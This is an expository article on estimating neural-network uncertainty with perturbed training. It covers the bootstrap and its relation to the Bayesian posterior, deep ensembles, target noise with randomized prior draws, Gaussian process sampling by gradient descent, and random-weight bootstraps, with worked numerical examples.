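# Training neural networks on randomly perturbed data to approximate the bootstrap and the Bayesian posterior

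## The bootstrap, the posterior and ensembles of networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. This produces one setting of the weights, and so one prediction for any new input. That prediction doesn't show how different it might have been with slightly different examples or another random start.

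One way to estimate the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions is to train the network many times, each time from new random weights and on a randomly perturbed copy of the data, and compare the results. Some researchers treat the trained networks as an approximation to the bootstrap distribution, which describes how much a fitted quantity would vary from one dataset to another. Others treat them as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, which describes what to believe about the parameters given the observed data. The two distributions are different but nearly coincide under certain conditions, and much of the theoretical case for the procedure depends on those conditions.

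### The bootstrap

Suppose a statistician has n observations from an unknown distribution and computes some estimate from them, say a median. How much would the estimate vary across fresh samples of the same size? Usually there are no fresh samples. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a substitute:

1. Treat the observed sample as if it were the whole population, with probability 1/n on each observation.
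2. Draw n observations from it with replacement. Some observations will turn up two or three times and others not at all.
3. Recompute the estimate on this new sample. Repeat many times, and take the spread of the recomputed values as the answer.

The bootstrap relies on the resample relating to the observed sample roughly as the observed sample relates to the population. It needs only a program that computes the estimate, not a formula for it. It also gives the correct large-sample variance for the median, unlike the older jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time. Its drawback is computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. Efron put the cost of a thousand repetitions of a small classification problem at four dollars on Stanford's mainframe. A neural network must also be refitted for each repetition, and a single fit can take days.

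Efron also warned that the bootstrap provides "approximate frequency statements, not approximate likelihood statements". A bootstrap standard deviation of 0.1 describes how much an estimate varies over repeated datasets, but does not by itself show how probable different values of the unknown quantity are.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian inference makes the latter kind of claim directly. It begins with a prior π(θ), a probability distribution over the parameters θ that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior:

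$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid \theta')\,\pi(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Bayes' rule raises the probability of parameter values that made the data probable and lowers the probability of the rest. It does not involve repeated datasets. Its denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the parameters, which nobody can compute exactly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers are therefore interested in procedures that need little compute and whose output resembles draws from the posterior.

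### When the two agree

The link between the two distributions is a classical result, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. With enough data the prior stops mattering, and the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value under which the data are most probable:

$$\theta \mid \text{data} \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta_n,\; \tfrac{1}{n}\, I(\theta_0)^{-1}\right)$$

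Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ observations, and $\theta_0$ is the true value. The Fisher information $I(\theta_0)$ measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter on average. The matrix $I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n$ is also the large-sample variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate over repeated datasets, and the bootstrap estimates this variance. So histograms of bootstrap estimates and of posterior draws end up with the same centre and width.

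Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, proved a version of this agreement that needs no parametric model, by placing a prior on the unknown distribution. Of the five statisticians he imagined, one computes the exact posterior, two use Bayesian variants of resampling, one uses Efron's bootstrap and one uses textbook large-sample formulas. Their intervals agree to first order as the sample grows. In Hjort's setting the posterior is still about twice as skewed as its resampling approximation, though both skews vanish in large samples. He concluded that the formally wrong habit of reading a bootstrap histogram as a posterior "isn't so incorrect after all".

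Jain and Bates (2025) give a small demonstration in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* with a two-parameter logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one input. They drew 100 samples from the true posterior and refitted the model to 100 bootstrapped datasets. Plotted side by side, the two sets of curves look almost alike.

A two-parameter model is an easy case, however. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, explains that the classical theorem requires a prior that is continuous near the true value and does not rule it out, a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow, and a single best-fitting parameter value. Networks violate the last condition because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function.

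The model must also be correct, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true data-generating process. If none does, the posterior can still narrow to a normal distribution around the best available setting, but with the wrong width. At that setting, the log-likelihood has average curvature D and its slope has variance V, both per observation. The posterior variance tends to $D^{-1}/n$, whereas the estimate varies over repeated datasets with variance $D^{-1}VD^{-1}/n$, known as the sandwich. The two variances are the same in a correct model, where D equals V, but generally differ in a wrong one. Because the bootstrap estimates variation over datasets, its variance then matches the sandwich rather than the posterior variance. *Variational bagging* (2025) explains that, as a result, ordinary Bayesian intervals from a wrong model cannot in general be expected to have the right coverage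 (the share of repeated datasets in which an interval contains the true value), however much data there is.

### Ten tosses of a coin

With little data, the bootstrap distribution and the posterior can differ noticeably even when the model is right. Take a coin that lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. Each draw in a bootstrap sample is heads with probability 0.7, so the proportion of heads in a resample has standard deviation √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), about 0.145. A uniform prior, under which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, gives a Beta(8, 4) posterior with mean 0.667 and standard deviation about 0.131. The prior acts like two extra tosses, one heads and one tails, which pull the mean towards one half. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two extra tosses are negligible, and both standard deviations round to 0.0145.

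If all ten tosses land heads, every resample is also ten heads, so the estimate is always 1 and the bootstrap spread is exactly zero. The posterior is Beta(11, 1), with mean 0.917 and standard deviation 0.077, and it leaves a 5% probability that the coin's chance of heads is below about 0.76. Ten tosses are not enough to establish that a coin never lands tails, so here the posterior is sensible and the bootstrap is not. Resampling can only draw outcomes that have already occurred, whereas the prior allows for tails.

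One repair is to add the prior's imaginary observations to the pool before resampling, as Hjort does. Twelve draws from a pool of eleven heads and one tail give a standard deviation of 0.080, close to the exact posterior value of 0.077. Another repair is to reweight the bootstrap results. *Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap* (Efron, 2013) simulates new datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and weights the refitted values to represent the posterior. This works only if the refitted values cover the region where the posterior has mass. After ten heads in ten tosses, the fitted model produces only heads, so every refit gives a heads probability of 1, and weighting cannot add other values.

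For a network, the missing tails correspond to regions of inputs with no training examples. Resampling adds no information about these regions. Any differences there between the trained copies come from how they extrapolate or from something the designer has added, such as a prior function (a fixed random network added to each copy's output). How the copies extrapolate depends partly on their random starting weights.

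### The procedure for networks

The general recipe, of which most published methods are variants, runs as follows.

1. Perturb the data. Resample the examples with replacement, or multiply each example's loss by a random weight (as in the Bayesian bootstrap), or add random noise to the target values.
2. Draw a seed, meaning the random choices of training other than the data: the initial weights, the order of the examples and the like.
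3. Train by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, compute the loss on a small random batch of examples and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with a new perturbation and a new seed until there are B networks, the members of the ensemble.
5. For a new input, run all B members. Take the average of their outputs as the prediction and the spread as the measure of uncertainty.

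A deep ensemble omits step 1, so its members train on the same full dataset and differ only in their seeds. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) popularized this version in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, with five members as the default, as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They also tried resampling, but it made results worse. A likely reason is that each member then trains on fewer distinct examples. A resample of size N includes a given example with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N. Resampling is a good source of variety when training on the same data always gives the same solution. But a network's loss has many separate minima, and in their experiments different initial weights and a different order of examples produced enough variety.

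The bootstrap argument concerns variation between datasets. A deep ensemble has no such variation, so its spread needs another justification. The full recipe does vary the data, but classical bootstrap theory assumes that refitting to the same data always gives the same estimate, whereas a network's fit also depends on the seed. The spread in step 5 therefore combines data variability, which comes from which examples happened to be in the dataset, with training randomness, which comes from the seed.

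### What the spread is supposed to measure

Users of ensembles mostly want to know whether more data would help. For that purpose, the literature divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the unpredictability that remains even when one knows the true data-generating process. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that process itself, due to limited information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

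Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so the boundary between it and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features the model receives. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added, which removes uncertainty that no number of further examples with only the first feature could have removed.

An average prediction cannot distinguish the two cases, since "50%" is the right summary of both. The spread of the members might. The usual measure for classification comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, who wanted to choose which unlabelled example to have labelled next. The ideal choice is the example whose label would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Computing that directly means measuring the entropy of a distribution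 over a huge parameter space. They used the fact that the quantity is a mutual information, which is symmetric: what the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. The calculation then needs only entropies of predicted labels. For an ensemble whose members predict $p_1, \dots, p_B$ it becomes

$$\text{disagreement} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\right) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H(p_b)$$

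where H is the Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In words, disagreement is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members. Two members are enough to see how it behaves:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
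|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, 0.5. When both members predict 0.5, as they would for a coin toss, the formula counts the whole bit as aleatoric uncertainty. When they predict 0.9 and 0.1, each is fairly confident but their predictions conflict, so more than half of the bit counts as epistemic.

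For numerical outcomes, the variance splits in the same way. If two members predict means of 10 and 14, each with a noise variance of 9, the combined prediction has a variance of 13, which is the average noise variance of 9 plus the variance of the two means, 4.

The formula can be applied to any set of predictions, whatever made them differ, but it equals the Bayesian quantity only when the members are draws from the posterior. Jain and Bates proved that, under conditions like those of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the ratio of posterior disagreement to bootstrap disagreement tends to 1 as the data grow, so bootstrap refits are an adequate replacement for posterior draws. Both disagreements shrink in proportion to 1/n. Jain and Bates grant that a correct model and identifiable parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks. With two classes, disagreement (in natural-log units)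 is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), so the same small variation produces about five times as much disagreement at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. Whether even the exact Bayesian quantity should be called epistemic uncertainty is disputed. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) regard it as only an estimate, and sometimes a very inaccurate one, of how much predictive uncertainty unlimited further data would remove.

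## Adding noise to the targets and to the prior

The bootstrap and the posterior agree only in large samples. For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, a different perturbation gives exact posterior samples for any number of observations. It adds fresh noise to every target and replaces the centre of the prior with a random draw from the prior. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and also shows how much of the spread comes from each of these two changes.

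### Why the samples are exact

In the model, each target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise:

$$y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \theta \sim N(\bar\theta,\, \tau^2 I)$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, and the prior has mean $\bar\theta$ and variance τ² in every direction. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. The posterior is then Gaussian, with

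$$\text{covariance } A^{-1}, \qquad \text{mean } A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\bar\theta}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad A = \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}$$

The matrix A is the precision, the inverse of the covariance. Its first term is the information from the data and its second the information from the prior. With a handful of parameters a computer can invert A and draw samples directly. With millions it cannot, but it may still be able to minimise a loss, and the following procedure needs nothing else:

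1. Add fresh noise to each target: $\tilde y_i = y_i + \zeta_i$, with $\zeta_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$.
2. Draw a parameter vector $\tilde\theta$ from the prior.
3. Find the θ that minimises the squared error on the noisy targets plus a penalty for distance from the draw:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2$$

4. For another sample, start again with new noise and a new draw.

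Setting the gradient of this loss to zero gives the solution

$$\theta^* = A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top \tilde y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\tilde\theta}{\tau^2}\right)$$

This is a linear function of Gaussian quantities, so it is also Gaussian, and we only need to check its mean and covariance. The noisy targets have mean y and the prior draws have mean $\bar\theta$, so the mean of θ* is the posterior mean. In the bracket, the target noise contributes a covariance of $X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X/\sigma^4 = X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the prior draw contributes $\tau^2 I/\tau^4 = I/\tau^2$, which add up to A. The covariance of θ* is therefore $A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance.

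The result depends on the bracket having covariance A. Dividing noise of variance σ² by σ² gives it variance 1/σ², which is the precision an observation adds in the direction of its input. The same reasoning applies to the prior draw.

The observed targets are already noisy, but they are fixed in the posterior, so their noise is the same for every member. The added noise only makes the members differ, and it averages out across them.

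The result appears as a lemma in work by three DeepMind researchers, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also give a second form, which follows from writing θ as the prior draw plus a correction φ:

$$\theta^* = \tilde\theta + \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\tilde\theta - x_i^\top\phi\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\|\phi\|^2$$

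The function $x^\top\tilde\theta$ is now the prior function, and training fits φ to the difference between the targets and this function, with an ordinary penalty towards zero. The two forms give the same answer in a linear model but not in a neural network, where adding two sets of weights is not the same as adding two outputs. Osband and colleagues found that the added prior function worked significantly better in their reinforcement-learning experiments.

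### Four observations

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and four observations, all at x = 1, whose targets average 2. The noise variance is 1 and the prior is N(0, 1). The posterior precision is 4 + 1 = 5, so the posterior has mean 8/5 = 1.6 and variance 1/5 = 0.2.

If the four noise values in one run sum to 0.8 and the prior draw is −0.5, the noisy targets sum to 8.8 and the solution is (8.8 − 0.5)/5 = 1.66. In the second form, the prior function predicts −0.5 at x = 1, so the differences between the noisy targets and this prediction sum to 10.8. The correction is 10.8/5 = 2.16, which gives the same solution, −0.5 + 2.16 = 1.66.

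Over many runs the solutions average 1.6. The four noise values contribute a variance of 4/25 = 0.16 and the prior draw contributes 1/25 = 0.04, which add up to the required 0.2. Anyone who leaves out a perturbation, and otherwise keeps the loss as it was, gets the right centre with too little spread:

| Perturbation | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target noise and prior draw | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
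| Target noise only | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Prior draw only | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the linear counterpart of a deep ensemble. The loss has a single minimum, so every member reaches the same solution, even with a different random start and order of examples. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression in general. Any spread in a deep ensemble must therefore come from the nonlinearity of its networks or from incomplete training.

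With n observations in this example, target noise supplies n/(n + 1) of the posterior variance and the prior draw supplies 1/(n + 1). With one observation the shares are equal, and with a hundred the prior draw accounts for about 1%. The prior draw still matters in large datasets, because they can contain little or no data about some directions in parameter space. If we add a second parameter, multiplying a feature that was zero in all four observations, the squared error doesn't depend on it. The penalty therefore sets it exactly to its prior draw, and across members it has the full prior variance of 1. With target noise alone, every member would set it to zero, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about a parameter it had no data on. Resampling fails in the same way when ten tosses all come up heads.

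### When the noise varies across inputs

Measurements are often noisier at some inputs than at others. If the noise variance is a known function σ²(x), the posterior gives less weight to the noisier observations, and the perturbed loss must do the same. Dwaracherla and colleagues show that the samples are again exact if the noise added to the target at each input x has variance σ²(x), the squared error at x is divided by σ²(x), and the penalty is $\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2/\tau^2$.

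The weighting of the errors is easy to forget. If two of the four observations in the example have noise variance 4 instead of 1, the posterior precision is 2 + 2/4 + 1 = 3.5, so the posterior variance is 0.286. The perturbed solutions have the same variance if the errors are weighted correctly. Adding the right amount of noise to each target but weighting all four errors equally gives a variance of (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1)/25 = 0.44, and the centre is generally wrong as well.

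Wider prior draws can make up for leaving out the target noise, but the width needed depends on how much information the data give about a parameter. In the original four-observation example, drawing from N(0, 5) instead of N(0, 1), with the penalty unchanged, gives the correct variance of 5/25 = 0.2. After a hundred observations, the draws would need a variance of 101. In a model with many parameters, the data give much more information about some than about others, so no single width suits them all.

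Dwaracherla and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let γᵢ be the average signal-to-noise ratio of one observation in direction i, and $\bar\gamma$ the average of these over the d directions. Take an ensemble without target noise whose mean is the posterior mean. After T observations, its expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior (a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions) is at least

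$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i}$$

The bound is zero when all directions are equally informative. With two directions whose ratios are 1.9 and 0.1, and a hundred observations, it is 0.79 nats no matter how one tunes the prior width. So leaving out target noise is harmful in only some problems.

### What must be known in advance

The procedure samples exactly from the posterior implied by the noise variance and prior that the user supplies, so if either is wrong, the samples come from the wrong posterior. In the four-observation example, the true noise variance is 1 and the correct posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. Assuming a noise variance of 4 gives samples with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Assuming the right noise variance but a prior variance of 0.25 instead of 1 gives mean 1 and variance 0.125. The user cannot detect either error from the spread of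 the members.

In practice, people estimate these quantities from the same data and treat the estimates as known, which ignores their uncertainty. When Osband and colleagues moved to neural networks, they avoided specifying a noise variance by resampling the data instead of adding Gaussian noise, so that the size of the perturbation could vary between situations.

The third requirement is an optimiser that reaches the minimum. Suppose gradient descent starts at zero in the example and stops after covering 90% of the distance. Every solution shrinks by a tenth, so the mean falls to 1.44 and the variance to 0.162. The review *High-dimensional Gaussian sampling* (2020) notes that samplers of this kind are exact in theory but become approximate when the solver is cut off after a fixed number of iterations. For a large linear model this numerical error is manageable, since the loss has one minimum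 and more computing brings the solution closer to it, but neither is guaranteed for a neural network.

### From oil reservoirs to Gaussian processes

Engineers used this procedure long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In groundwater and petroleum work, they estimate the properties of buried rock at many locations from sparse measurements of pressure and flow. Many maps of the rock fit such data, so a single best estimate is of limited use. Ba, de Wiljes and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of minimising a randomised loss to Kitanidis and to Oliver and colleagues in *Randomized maximum likelihood based posterior sampling*. In randomised maximum likelihood, the engineer draws a random map from the prior, adds noise to the measurements, and adjusts the map until it fits the noisy measurements while staying close to the original draw.

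Pressure doesn't depend linearly on the permeability of the rock, so the samples are only approximate. Ba and colleagues derive weights that would correct them, but the exact weights require second derivatives of the flow model, which are infeasible to compute in large problems. Practitioners mostly use the samples unweighted. *Hybrid iterative ensemble smoother for history matching of hierarchical models* (2022), which applies the method to reservoir models, also reports that the samples are exact only for linear relationships, but adds that the method can sample accurately from some posteriors with several peaks.

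In signal processing, the same idea is called perturbation-optimization. *Efficient sampling of high-dimensional Gaussian fields* (2011) states it for a precision matrix that is a sum of any number of terms, not just one for the data and one for the prior. The method draws a random vector with the matching covariance for each term, then minimises the combined squared error. In work on inverse problems, where the task is to infer a cause from indirect measurements, the idea is called randomize-then-optimize. *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) distinguishes two versions. If the measurement process is linear and the distributions are Gaussian, each minimiser is a posterior sample. If the process is nonlinear, each minimiser is only a proposal, which a further random step, the Metropolis-Hastings test, accepts or rejects.

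One advantage of perturbed fits is that they produce independent samples, so they can run in parallel. The usual alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, produces each sample by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring samples resemble each other and it can be hard to tell when the chain has run long enough. *3D Uncertainty Quantification for Photoacoustic Tomography* (2026) uses perturbed fits in a medical imaging method that reconstructs tissue from the sound it emits when light heats it. Only the right-hand side of the least-squares problem changes between samples, so they can all use the same implementation of the imaging model.

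Machine-learning researchers call the procedure sample-then-optimise, after a 2017 paper on Bayesian linear models by Matthews and colleagues. Its largest applications so far have been to Gaussian processes.

### Sampling Gaussian processes by gradient descent

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Bayesian linear regression is a special case, and in general a Gaussian process behaves like linear regression with a possibly infinite number of features. The procedure therefore carries over. If f is a random function from the prior, ε is fresh noise and K is the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, then

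$$f(\cdot) + k(\cdot, X)\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\big(y - f(X) - \varepsilon\big)$$

is an exact sample from the posterior. This is the second form of the lemma again, with a prior function plus a fitted correction. (Subtracting the noise is equivalent to adding it, because its distribution is symmetric.)

K has a row and a column for each of the n training examples, so inverting it directly takes time proportional to n³, which limits direct methods to around 10,000 examples. Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the inversion with training. They compute the posterior mean once. Then, for each sample, they draw a function from the prior, fit a regression to its noisy values at the training inputs, and subtract the fit from the function. The difference is the error that regression on these inputs makes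 when the true function is known, and adding it to the posterior mean gives the sample. Noisy targets make the gradients from small batches erratic, so they moved the noise into the penalty term, which leaves the minimum in the same place.

They tested the method on nine regression datasets with between 15,000 and about two million examples. Gradient descent did not fully converge in the time allowed, and the resulting error was concentrated just beyond the edges of the data. They measured this on a one-dimensional problem with 10,000 examples, where the exact posterior was available, using the Wasserstein distance between the exact and approximate predictive distributions (roughly, how far one must move probability to turn one into the other). The distance was small among the data, where gradient descent converges quickly. It was also small far from the data, where the correction fades to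 nothing and the sample equals the prior function whether or not training has finished. At the edges, the correction still matters but gradient descent learns it slowly, so the samples stay too close to the prior. Models begin to extrapolate there, so users have particular reason to consult the uncertainty in that region.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Gaussian Processes Done Right* (Lin, Padhy and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by an overlapping group, removed much of this shortfall. Its method, stochastic dual descent, minimises a different loss that has the same minimum but is better conditioned. On one dataset it remained stable with steps up to 500 times larger. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, where lower is better. This measure depends on the spread of the posterior samples as well as the mean, because the researchers estimated the predictive variance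 from 64 samples. Conjugate gradients, a standard iterative solver, ran to a tight tolerance on the two smaller datasets, so its results there can stand in for exact sampling.

| Dataset | Examples | Earlier gradient method | Stochastic dual descent | Conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | 15,000 | −0.70 | −1.18 | −1.17 |
| KEGG directed | 49,000 | −0.62 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| House electric | 2 million | −1.09 | −1.46 | 2.07 (stopped early) |

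On the smaller datasets, dual descent gives practically the same results as the near-exact solver. At two million examples there is no exact answer to compare with, and testing on held-out data can only show which approximation predicts better.

Two years later, *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best available approximation could still be improved. It uses a solver that corrects for curvature within large blocks of examples. On a household-electricity dataset with 1.84 million examples, again with 64 samples, the solver reached a negative log-likelihood of −2.35, against −1.80 for dual descent with the best of three step sizes. With the largest step size, dual descent diverged on all six of the paper's datasets. The paper also fits a model to data on 331 million New York taxi rides, but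 computes only the posterior mean because 64 samples did not fit in memory. Sampling, unlike prediction, has therefore been demonstrated only up to about two million examples.

In many applications, data keep arriving and every posterior sample has to be refitted. Dong, Lin and Hernández-Lobato (2025), in *Warm-Starting Iterative Gaussian Processes for Faster Sequential Inference*, start each new fit from the previous solution. In their regression tests, which grew the data from 1,000 examples to 1,100, the warm start removed 70–80% of the initial distance to the solution for the new posterior mean. It sped up stochastic gradient descent by a factor of up to 2.2 and another solver, alternating projections, by a factor of up to 19. With a fixed number of iterations, it gave more accurate samples because the solver stopped closer to the solution.

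Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, applied the idea to neural networks, relying on the fact that an extremely wide network trains almost like a linear model. They train each network with a penalty that pulls its weights towards their random starting values, which take the place of the prior draw. However, the loss they print does not add noise to the targets. In the four-observation example, that omission would give a variance of 0.04 instead of the posterior's 0.2.

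## Giving the training examples random weights

Adding noise to the targets gives the right spread only if the user knows how noisy the data are. The method also needs numerical targets, since there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a label such as "cat". Random weights avoid both problems. Each ensemble member trains on the original examples, but each example's loss is multiplied by a random weight. The members differ because these weights are drawn separately for each one.

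### One algorithm with two meanings

Write ℓ(θ, xᵢ) for the loss of parameter θ on example i. The procedure for one member is:

1. Draw n independent numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divide them by their average. The results g₁, …, gₙ are the weights, and they sum to n.
2. Find the θ that minimises $\sum_i g_i\,\ell(\theta, x_i)$.
3. For another member, start again with new weights.

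These weights, divided by n, follow the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, which is uniform over all ways of splitting a total of 1 into n parts. The classic bootstrap is the same procedure with whole-number weights, which count how often each example appears in the resample, and about 37% of them are zero. Dirichlet weights are always positive, so every member trains on every example, though roughly a tenth of the weights are below 0.1 before division by n.

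Statisticians arrived at this procedure twice, for different reasons. The Bayesian bootstrap, which Rubin introduced in 1981, treats the distribution that the data came from as unknown. Each set of weights defines a distribution that puts probability gᵢ/n on observation i. This distribution is a posterior draw under a prior over distributions that carries almost no information. The statistician then computes the quantity of interest, such as a mean or a median, from the drawn distribution.

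Newton and Raftery's weighted likelihood bootstrap (1994) uses a parametric model p(x | θ), with −log p as the loss. It raises each observation's likelihood to the power of its random weight, multiplies the results, and takes the θ that maximizes the product as an approximate draw from the model's posterior.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, connected Newton and Raftery's method to the Bayesian bootstrap. Suppose we want the θ with the highest expected log-likelihood under the unknown data distribution. Computing it for a distribution drawn from the Bayesian bootstrap means minimising the same weighted loss that Newton and Raftery minimise. The samples are therefore an approximate posterior for someone who trusts the model, and an exact one for someone who puts the prior on the data distribution instead. The second interpretation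 doesn't need a likelihood, so Lyddon and colleagues extended it to any loss function and called the result the loss-likelihood bootstrap.

For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, the weighted proportion of heads follows a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.138. The standard deviation is 0.145 under the classic bootstrap and 0.131 under the posterior with a uniform prior, so random weighting falls between the two. If all ten tosses land heads, every weighted proportion is 1, as with resampling.

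### The sandwich covariance

The large-sample behaviour of the procedure depends on two matrices, both averages over the true data distribution at the best parameter value θ₀, the one that minimises the expected loss:

$$J = E\left[\nabla^2 \ell(\theta_0, x)\right], \qquad I = E\left[\nabla\ell(\theta_0, x)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_0, x)^\top\right]$$

J is the curvature of the expected loss. I is the variance of the gradient from one example to another. (For a log-likelihood loss these are the D and V of the first section, and I equals the Fisher information if the model is correct.) Under regularity conditions, Lyddon and colleagues prove that the samples $\tilde\theta$ approach a normal distribution around the ordinary, unweighted estimate $\hat\theta$:

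$$\tilde\theta \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,J^{-1} I J^{-1}\right)$$

The covariance can be derived from the gradients of the n examples, which sum to zero at $\hat\theta$. Random weights change the total gradient there to $\sum_i (g_i - 1)\nabla\ell_i$. Each weight has a variance of about 1, so this total has covariance nI. The minimum shifts until the curvature nJ cancels the total gradient, so the shift is $-(nJ)^{-1}$ times that gradient. The covariance of the shift is therefore $(nJ)^{-1}(nI)(nJ)^{-1}$, which is the sandwich divided by n.

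The posterior's covariance is instead $J^{-1}/n$, as explained in the first section, and the two generally agree only when the model is correct, so that $I = J$. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature of the assumed likelihood, while the spread from random weights also depends on how much the examples actually vary.

### A mean with the wrong variance

Suppose someone estimates a mean from 100 measurements, assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The loss is (x − θ)²/2. Its curvature is 1, so J = 1. Its gradient is θ − x, which has the variance of the measurements, so I = 4. With a flat prior, the two methods give:

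| Method | Variance of θ | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.01 | ±0.20 | 67% |
| Random weights | 0.04 | ±0.39 | 95% |

Over repeated datasets, the sample mean has variance 4/100 = 0.04. An exact formula from Lyddon and colleagues gives the weighted samples an average variance of 4 × 99/(100 × 101), or 0.0392, which is only 2% too small at this sample size. The posterior variance, by contrast, can also be too large. If the true variance of the data were 0.25, it would still be 0.01, four times the correct value.

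Nie and Ročková (2022), in *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference*, observed the same effect in a simulated regression with 500 examples and 50 inputs, using absolute error as the loss. Treating this loss as a log-likelihood implies noise about a seventh as large as the noise they simulated. Over ten runs, 90% intervals from the resulting posterior contained the true nonzero coefficients only 38% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals from random weights.

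The example of the mean does not show that random weights give a better answer in general. Ordinary Bayesian inference would give a posterior variance of about 0.04 if the statistician treated the variance as unknown. Random weights compensated for the wrong assumed variance without anyone having to notice the error, but they cannot correct an estimate centred in the wrong place. The posterior describes what to believe about θ assuming the model is true. When the model is wrong, the weighted samples describe where the best-fitting θ lies. For example, if the true relationship is curved and the model is a straight line, the weights give a sound interval for the best-fitting line, which may be far from the curve.

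*Introducing prior information in Weighted Likelihood Bootstrap with applications to model misspecification* (Pompe, 2021) compares the methods' predictions by the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of a new observation and the predicted one. In large samples, random weights predict better than the ordinary posterior by this measure whenever I and J differ. But they can predict worse than a power posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power η before applying Bayes' rule. With one parameter, this happens if 1 < I/J < 1/η or 1/η < I/J < 1.

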